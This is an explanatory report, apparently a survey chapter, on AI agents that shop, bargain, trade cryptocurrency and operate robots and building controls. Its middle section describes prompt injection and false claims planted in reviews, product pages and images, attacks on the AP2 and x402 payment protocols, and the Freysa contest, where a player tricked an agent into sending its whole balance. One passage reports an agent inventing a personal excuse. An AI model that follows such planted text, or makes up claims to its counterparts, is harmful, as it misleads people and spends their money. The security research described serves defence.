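A new version of a model can change these habits without the buyer noticing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one. Sellers can also adapt their product descriptions to agents. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying, though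 three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no statistically significant effect.

The mock shop had no detailed product pages, and the researchers didn't test human shoppers in it for comparison. People also favour products near the top of a page and those with badges, and the agents were about as sensitive to price as published estimates suggest humans are. The experiment therefore can't show that delegating a purchase leaves buyers worse off than doing the shopping themselves.

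### Taking the first offer

In a market where sellers also use agents, the buyer's agent has to collect offers as well as compare listings. In Microsoft's simulation *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents ordered meals from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors for simulated customers. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

In the simulation, a customer loses the full price of any order that doesn't meet all their requirements. The customer's benefit is *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of getting everything requested, set at twice the average price, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average and the customer wants outdoor seating, an $11 order from a restaurant with a terrace brings a benefit of $11. If the restaurant has no terrace, the customer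 loses $11, even though the payment and the food are both correct.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses for each request. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, though the commercial models still beat a rule of always buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

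When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents' habit of accepting early offers is part of the problem. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The tendency was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The researchers estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

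That ratio does not measure how much money customers lost. The researchers tested the effect of search-result order with three identical businesses, and if their offers were also identical, accepting the first cost the customer nothing. Accepting the first offer costs the customer money when a poor offer arrives before a good one, which is more likely when the agent has contacted businesses that don't suit the customer. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together.

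Unlike Allouah and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for a particular position in the search results. Bansal's agents talked to businesses before choosing, whereas Allouah's chose directly from a mock shop's page. Position bias measured in one kind of shop may therefore not carry over to another. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

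### Bargaining over colleagues' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their price limits and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week, without consulting the people they represented.

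Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which run was real or how the runs differed. In the real run, which used only Opus, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the goods.

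In the mixed runs, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

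These estimates come only from completed deals. Anthropic acknowledges that they overstate Opus's advantage at haggling if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, though a participant would benefit from either skill. Haiku represented nobody in the real run, so no employee lost money by having the weaker agent.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. They gave Opus deals an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked them to rank the sets of purchases and sales from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set.

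A split of 17 to 11 could easily occur by chance, but 28 people were too few to reveal a moderate preference. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Still, the result makes it doubtful that customers would abandon a weak agent on their own, especially since real customers never see how another agent would have done.

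Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and most of the $6 difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for this.

The agents also made mistakes unrelated to price. One bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another, arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person online. The participants were volunteers and colleagues who had little reason to cheat one another, so the trial provides little evidence about bargaining with strangers.

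### Bargaining with private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a harder problem, in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller does. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks both are equally likely. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*.

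The seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*, and the buyer's is 60 times expected sales, minus *T*. By the newsvendor rule, the quantity that maximizes their combined profit covers demand with probability 30/(30 + 30), or one half. Because demand is bell-shaped, that quantity equals average demand. If average demand is 80 with a standard deviation of 10, expected sales are about 76. The combined profit is then about 2,160, compared with about 960 if average demand is 40. A buyer who expects high demand can therefore gain by pretending to expect low demand, and a careful seller has to make offers that discourage this.

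In theory, perfectly rational negotiators would agree after an average of 1.25 rounds. The agents took 2.98, but they reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available profit. The extra rounds reduce profit more when deals lose value faster. The agents were told how quickly a deal would lose value for each side, and with that loss included, they captured only 66.2% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between agents takes only seconds.

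Some agents also accepted deals that would lose money on average. Suppose a buyer with an average demand of 40 units agrees to take 80 for 2,500. It can expect to sell 40 for 2,400, an expected loss of 100. Agents had instructions to reject such contracts, but the least capable group of models accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in none.

If the last figure comes from that group's 720 negotiations in the main test, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, a firm that signs 10,000 contracts would lose money on about 40 of them. When the firm knows the costs and expected demand, an ordinary program can easily catch these errors by calculating both sides' profits before the agent accepts. But firms often have to estimate these figures, and the check is less reliable when the estimates are wrong.

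Capability did not determine which side got the larger share of the profit. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model got nearly all the profit when it bargained with itself, but only 27% when it sold to other developers' best models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer reduced the buyer's share slightly, from 37.9% to 35.2%.

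This qualifies Project Deal's result. Anthropic compared two models from one developer, and in Liang and Xu's OpenAI results, too, the stronger of two related models does better. But a firm that picks the highest-scoring model from any developer may still get one that negotiates poorly for its side of the negotiation. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, so the two experiments don't overlap directly.

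The two studies' findings on instructions also appear to conflict. In Liang and Xu's study, the level of patience agents were told to have explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced, whereas aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal. One possible reason is that the patience figures changed the payoffs the agents were told to pursue, and both sides knew those figures. Telling an agent to negotiate hard changes neither what a deal is worth nor what the other side knows.

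Better bargaining does not guarantee a more profitable business either. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models ran a simulated online shop for a year, Claude Opus 4.7 was best at bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle financially. Two runs with GPT-5.5 ran out of cash and went bankrupt as early as day 17, before the shop had received any revenue.

### Trading contests

In Alpha Arena, a contest organised by the research lab Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. The models received the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance.

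The first season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The models together lost about 30% of the money. The contest shows that an agent can lose more than half of an account within weeks, but it is poor evidence that Qwen3 Max trades well.

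Suppose a trader has no skill and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 80%. Standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so over a fortnight, or 1/26 of a year, it is 80%/√26, or about 16%. Such a trader would gain at least 22%, as Qwen3 Max did, about 8% of the time. If six of them competed and their luck was independent, at least one would gain that much in about 39% of contests. The losses in Alpha Arena suggest that some models took much bigger risks than this, which would make a large gain by luck more likely.

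Skill takes far longer to detect. If skill adds an average of *m* a year to a trader's returns, and those returns have a yearly standard deviation of *s*, then over *T* years skill contributes *mT* and luck typically contributes *s*√*T*. Skill's contribution is twice the typical contribution of luck when *T* = (2*s*/*m*)². A trader whose skill added 40% a year, with the same 80% standard deviation, would need 16 years to reach that point, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

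The next season nearly reversed the ranking. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that in December 2025 Grok 4.20 came first and GPT-5.1 second, after earlier versions of both had finished at the bottom. The new models may have been better traders, or the earlier ones may have been unlucky. Grok 4.20 gained 12% on average and made money in all four of the season's competitions, which is stronger evidence of skill than a single win. But all four took place during the same two weeks, so the same favourable market could have helped it in all of them. Running several copies of each model would show how much its results vary by chance within one market. Only repeating the contest in rising, falling and flat markets could show whether Grok 4.20's profits last.

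## Can outsiders steer what an agent spends?

Sellers, reviewers and strangers can all influence what an agent buys, and in many tests published in 2026 they succeeded more than half the time. In Anthropic's own tests, its newest models with added safeguards resisted nearly every hidden command. False claims about products still mislead many models. A single successful attempt costs far more when nobody can reverse the payment.

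### Why reading exposes an agent

An ordinary shopping program stores a helmet's price as a number and its description as text to display, so nothing in the description can make the program place an order. But an agent's model reads the description in the same run of text as the parent's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Price?* that the agent has no reliable way to treat the request as instructions and the page as data. An operator can add labels that mark the page as untrusted, but the labels are also text, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

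The agent can't ignore the page either, because it has to rely on some of what sellers write, such as which sizes are in stock, to choose a helmet.

### Four routes to the money

Some attackers talk to the agent until it agrees to a bad deal, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did with Claudius. The operator is best placed to prevent this, by setting a minimum price or maximum payment in a program that no conversation can change. Developers can train models to be firmer, but they don't know what a particular shop can afford to give away.

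Shoppers can't guard against prompt injection because they usually don't see the planted text. A marketplace can screen reviews and descriptions for such text, the model's developer can train it not to follow commands found there, and the company that builds the agent can restrict what the agent may do after reading an outside page.

Attackers can use false sellers and tools to exploit the steps before a purchase, when the agent finds a seller and learns which tools to use. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note that agents treat a tool's description as instructions for using it. They also found that AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, does not require a signature on the electronic cards agents use to introduce themselves, so an attacker could alter one. Registries can check who sellers are, protocol designers can require signatures, and operators can reject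 any tool whose description has changed since they approved it.

A thief who steals an agent's signing key doesn't have to deceive the model, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. Authority that is too broad helps every kind of attacker. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant's terms led the agent to request authority to spend up to $80, payable to anyone, and the user approved it as a safety margin. The merchant then charged $80. OpenAI's Operator had similarly excessive authority through Fowler's saved cards, when he had asked it only to find eggs. Operators and wallet providers can protect keys and enforce limits, and users can refuse to authorise more than they meant to spend.

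### Text planted on shop pages

Wang and colleagues tested two web-browsing agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, in a working replica of an online shop. Each agent ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers could change only what a real reviewer or seller controls, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The researchers ran 156 of these page-based attacks three times on each of the four agent-model combinations, for a total of 1,872 runs.

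With NanoBrowser, the attacks succeeded in 41.7% of runs on GPT-5 and 68.6% on Gemini. With Browser Use, the rates for the two models were nearly the same, at 53.0% and 53.9%. An operator therefore can't tell how vulnerable its agent is from the model alone.

Attacks aimed at the shopper, such as unwanted purchases or leaked addresses, succeeded about half the time but disrupted the shopper's own task in fewer than 19% of runs. The shopper would often receive the right product and have no reason to suspect an attack. The attacks worked best when they resembled the shopper's request. When the attacker promoted a product from the category the shopper wanted, the two agents bought it in 71% and 79% of runs, compared with 31% and 28% when it came from another category.

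Some attacks failed only because the agent got lost while shopping and never reached the planted text. Browser Use followed the text in 70.8% of full tasks, but in 97.2% of runs that started at the text. An agent that gets better at finding products without getting better at resisting planted text will therefore follow it more often.

Outsiders can also use pictures to steer what an agent buys. In a small experiment with three multipacks of Diet Pepsi, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the photograph of the least popular pack, and its share of the agents' choices rose from 10% to 77%. A filter that reads only text would have missed those claims.

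These agents ran on models from 2025, so the rates probably overstate the risk to a shopper who uses the strongest models of late 2026. They may still be reasonable estimates for operators that use older or cheaper models.

### False facts instead of commands

Developers can train a model to refuse commands that appear on a web page. A statement that the cheaper helmet has been discontinued contains no command to refuse. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how often such a claim moved a model from a cheaper product to a dearer one. They used 90 scenarios, with these results for some of the models:

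| Model | Misled by the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Paying for a more capable model did not reliably help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the smaller model from its generation. Claude Opus 5 usually resisted by checking stock with the merchant, suggesting a third product or declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand. This caution could also lead a model to reject true claims, for instance when the cheaper helmet really has sold out.

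*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 attempts to mislead models through industrial product documents. Of these, 65.1% succeeded, as did 62.8% of those in procurement tasks. False data was the most effective method in every task, with a 74% success rate in procurement, while attempts to override the model's instructions were generally less effective. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text in search results and product pages led a shopping agent to choose options two to three times as expensive. One agent paid $49.99 after seeing a price of $13.71.

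Louck and colleagues did not test human shoppers, many of whom would also believe a false stock notice. But one sentence on a popular page can mislead every agent that runs on the same model.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected their most effective sentence all 8 times they pasted it into the chat, but followed it all 12 times it fetched it from a web page. When the page didn't contain the sentence, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. Its filter evidently checked what the user typed but not the web pages it read, which is where an attacker would normally put such a sentence.

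### Security tests of payment protocols

AP2's signed mandates prove what a user authorised, but not whether somebody misled the agent that prepared the purchase. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, published the first known attacks of this kind on AP2. They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, up from none of ten without the instructions. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate of this attack could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

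Louck and colleagues then tested the sample shopping agent that Google distributes with version 0.2 of AP2. The agent runs on a Gemini Flash-Lite model. Text from a dishonest merchant made it look up a stranger's payment details in 45 of 50 trials. In 28 of another 50 trials, the merchant's text corrupted the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, and the cart still passed AP2's signature checks.

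Both rates come from the third version of the researchers' wording. The first version of the payment-details attack worked only 32% of the time and the second 60%, with the same model throughout. A low success rate in a security test may therefore mean only that the testers stopped early. Google accepted the payment-details leak as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it.

According to Louck and colleagues, AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document and rely on limits in the mandate to cap the damage. But those limits are left empty in the sample agent for purchases that a user confirms in person. The sample agent for unattended purchases does set them, so the researchers checked its limits against corrupted purchases from 27 models. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling equal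 to the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices but let through all 597 unwanted extras, because these had not changed the total.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk. They demonstrated all eight on a system they had built, because they found no complete public AP2 deployment to test. The catalogue does not measure how often these threats occur in practice.

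Researchers have also examined x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay for web services. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that x402 carries far more real traffic than its rivals, and lists five rules that a secure deployment must follow, such as never letting one authorisation pay for two purchases. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes research that confirmed violations of such rules in x402's official software and live deployments. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 "is not yet fully secure by construction". Such flaws don't depend on how easily the model can be manipulated, so the protocol's designers and the firms that run it have to fix them.

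### The Freysa contest

Freysa was an agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency in a public contest in 2024. Players paid for each message they sent to try to get it to release the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 482 attempts, one player got the agent to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it. The agent called the function and sent the player the whole balance, worth $47,316.

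This was a game with willing players, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals rob agents. It does show why a long record of refusals offers little protection. The technology site The Decoder reports that 195 people took part and the fee reached $4,500. However, increases of 0.78% would have brought it to only about $420 by the 482nd message, so $4,500 was probably the cap that The Block mentions. At $420, a player needed slightly less than a 1% chance of winning to make another attempt worthwhile. Planting a false review costs almost nothing, so that attack can be profitable even with a tiny chance of success.

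### When nobody can reverse the payment

Suppose 10,000 agents read a web page with a planted command, and one in 500 follows it. Twenty agents then pay the attacker. If each pays $40 by card, the attacker receives $800, but the shoppers can dispute the charges, and the card companies may block the seller after the first complaints. If each of the twenty instead controls a cryptocurrency wallet that holds $5,000 and has no spending limit, the attacker can take $100,000, and nobody can reverse the transfers.

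Giving an agent a wallet raises the possible loss from the price of a purchase to the whole balance. It also means that complaints or fraud checks after a payment can no longer recover the money, so every defence has to work the first time, before the agent pays.

### Training and filters

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, according to the technology site VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported results for 14 similar scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in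 only one scenario, though the two tests may have used different attacks.

The card also compares models from different developers, using 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, some of which tried to cause unintended payments. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. An operator whose work resembles one of these could therefore face a much higher risk than the average.

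Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but Louck and colleagues found that Opus 5 resists false stock claims, which gives Anthropic's results some independent support. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filters add a second barrier. Anthropic's strongest set, called auto mode, includes one filter that inspects what the agent reads and another that can block what it tries to do. Anthropic tested it in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. These results are for models that reason at length before acting:

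| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 | 0 |

Earlier filters helped much less. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2.3%, and attackers may invent methods that the test does not include.

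The card's results on prompt injection also don't show how many legitimate tasks auto mode blocked, so an agent that refused every purchase would get a perfect score too. Louck and colleagues report that their own, much simpler text filter wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a deliberately varied test. If one listing in 1,000 were malicious, such a filter would raise about 120 false alarms for every malicious listing, and users would soon learn to click through them. Attackers who could see the filter's verdicts and try again also got 79% of their cart-corrupting commands past it.

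### Keeping untrusted text away from the payment

A designer can keep bad text from reaching the part of the system that pays, instead of trying to recognise it. One model reads the pages but can't spend money. It passes only certain kinds of values, such as a price or a yes-or-no answer, to the part that can. A number can't contain a command, although it can still be false. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies this idea to a shopping agent based on WebShop and tests it against a reviewer who tries to stop the agent from buying the right product.

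Such separation can also withhold information the agent needs. Louck and colleagues report that CaMeL, another design of this type, reduces performance on ordinary tasks by several percentage points. The WebShop agent completed only about 23% of its tasks even without an attack, so a drop in performance measured on that agent might not apply to current agents that complete about 60%.

Louck and colleagues propose checking the purchase instead of the text. Their system lets the agent look up payment details only for the user who is logged in. It also rejects any cart whose items, prices or payee differ from what the shop displayed. In the researchers' tests, these checks stopped both AP2 attacks that relied on commands and blocked no legitimate purchases. However, they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false stock claims, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

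For those carts, the system asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. By design, this rule flagged all 68. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice. Those 16 requests stated no budget, while the other eight did.

The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. But their rule treats anything within the budget as authorised, so a false claim could still switch the parent's purchase from a $29 helmet to a $39 one without a warning. Asking about every more expensive choice would reveal the substitution, but only to a parent who reads the question before accepting.

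## How reliable are language models at operating physical equipment?

Language models can connect to unfamiliar equipment and choose sensible settings for a controller that makes the rapid adjustments. They are much less reliable at judging a machine's surroundings or moving its parts themselves. In a 2025 test of household deliveries, the best model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Models have improved since then, but a 2026 review of 66 studies on heating and cooling found none that reported sustained operation in a real building.

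### Three ways to connect a model to a machine

A model can instruct people to do the physical work, as Luna did with the staff when it ran Andon Market. People can refuse instructions that make no sense, as the baristas in Stockholm did when Mona suggested cooking eggs in a high-speed oven.

A model can also set targets for a conventional controller. The agent in the frozen-food warehouse sets a target temperature, and a thermostat turns the compressor on and off. A bad target can still ruin the fish, but the thermostat keeps the temperature steady between the agent's decisions.

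A language model that commands motors or valves directly has to issue every movement and correction itself. It can instead write a control program for an ordinary computer to run. The program reacts within milliseconds, however long the model took to write it, but a flaw in it may go unnoticed until the machine moves.

### Why machines are harder than checkouts

A moving machine, unlike a checkout page, keeps going while the agent works out its reply. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on simulated robots and some of those models on a real robot dog. Replies usually took 5 to 15 seconds when the model received one or two images, and 15 to 60 seconds when recent Claude models reasoned at length. A robot walking at one metre per second would travel 5 to 15 metres while waiting for the faster replies.

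Keeping a legged robot upright by controlling its joints takes about 83 commands a second. The models sent one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The same delay hardly matters in a cold store that takes hours to warm up. Whether a model is fast enough depends on how far the equipment can move, heat up or fill before the next command arrives.

Models also get poorer information when they operate machines. A shop lists its prices as text, but a model controlling a robot often has to work out distances and directions from a camera image. In one of Berman's trials, Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table, saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot dog charging at the glass. People stopped the robot before it hit anything.

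Giving models more pictures did not generally solve this problem. Colouring the camera image by distance made little difference, but telling the model which way the robot faced helped in every configuration that Berman and colleagues tried. In tests with a simulated robot arm, they gave models a pointer that reported which object lay at a chosen spot and how far away it was, and Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

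Physical effects, like the thawing of the fish, are also harder to undo. Adding an approval step is harder too, because a walking robot would need approval before every step, whereas a purchase needs it only once, before the money is committed.

### Household deliveries

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could run a delivery robot at Andon Labs. The robot has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. Its own software maps the building, plans paths and avoids obstacles, so the model only has to choose actions such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message on Slack.

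Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people then steered the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
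| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of 4 metres or less | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Make a whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| All tasks | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. That is too few attempts to show whether it is more reliable than Claude Opus 4.1, which succeeded 37% of the time, or GPT-5, which succeeded 30% of the time. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be due to chance.

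The robot's software handled the driving, so most of the failures were errors of judgement. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked the robot six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Models planning a route to the kitchen repeatedly chose points in a straight line, regardless of walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed moves had let the robot drift around the corner.

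The pass-or-fail scoring does not distinguish between some very different failures. When Claude Opus 4.1 had to find the butter, it identified the right bag as the likely one, tried to get a better view, lost track of its position and gave up. A confident wrong answer would have scored the same, although an operator would usually prefer a robot that stops when it is lost.

The robot also drove down stairs. It began to avoid them once the researchers told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot, but models still often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. In one case, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and drove it over the edge. An operator can mention a known danger such as stairs in the instructions, but can't list every danger in a building.

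### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model helps people who have little experience with robots. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams of four and gave only one team access to Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller, then wrote their own software to steer the robot, and finally tried to make it fetch the ball without human control.

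The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest way of connecting because of a false claim online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. But that team was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position. Because there was only one team with Claude and one without, some of these differences may come from who happened to be on each team.

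The most dangerous moment of the day came from a human arithmetic error. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and switched it off. An interlock that stopped the motors near an obstacle would have prevented the danger, whoever had made the mistake.

In a second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to a new task. Over three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

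These times compare the model with newcomers, not with robotics engineers. They still show striking progress, because the previous year's Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot by itself. Opus 4.7 also needed about a tenth as much code as the team that had worked with Claude.

Opus 4.7 could not make the robot fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball but pushed it with too little control. Each nudge sends a beach ball in a slightly different direction, so the program has to detect where the ball went and adjust the next push. People could fetch the ball with the handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched it. The model was quickest at the parts of the job that most resemble ordinary programming, where it can run its code, read the error message and try again.

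### Moving the robot or supervising it

According to Berman and colleagues, a model's success depends as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model itself. When models directed a simulated robot arm's hand step by step, they rarely finished kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its 200 attempts, and several models never succeeded.

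The legged robots were harder still. Those simulations paused while the model prepared each direct command, so the results show what models could do if they replied instantly. Even so, no model got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable.

Models did better when they only chose the robot dog's speed and direction and left the leg movements to a neural network trained for walking. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven simulated navigation tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40. With a real robot dog, no model completed a single loop of the office corridors. Models missed turnings, or turned too far and went back the way they had come. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a small bin as out of the way and walked the robot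 into it. The robot's leg caught the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Adding a language model to a working controller can make it perform worse. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a neural network trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On the 40 standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview interfered too often, rejecting movements that would have succeeded.

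The result was different on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself. Several models had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A supervising model may therefore help when the job keeps changing, but hurt performance when added to a controller that already works well. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

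### Heating and cooling buildings

A slow language model is better suited to running a building's heating and cooling than to controlling a robot, because a room takes minutes or hours to change temperature. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and two of those describe the same trial. Of the 15 studies about controlling equipment, 12 relied on simulation alone.

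Sawada and colleagues let a model choose the heating and cooling settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. The model received sensor readings, office workers' comments and heat maps of the room. Energy use fell by 47.9% compared with the baseline. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which proposes a controller for buildings with several zones, notes that dissatisfaction with comfort also fell in this trial, by 26.3%. Thermal images of the building did not significantly improve the balance between energy use and comfort, which fits Berman's finding that extra pictures often add little.

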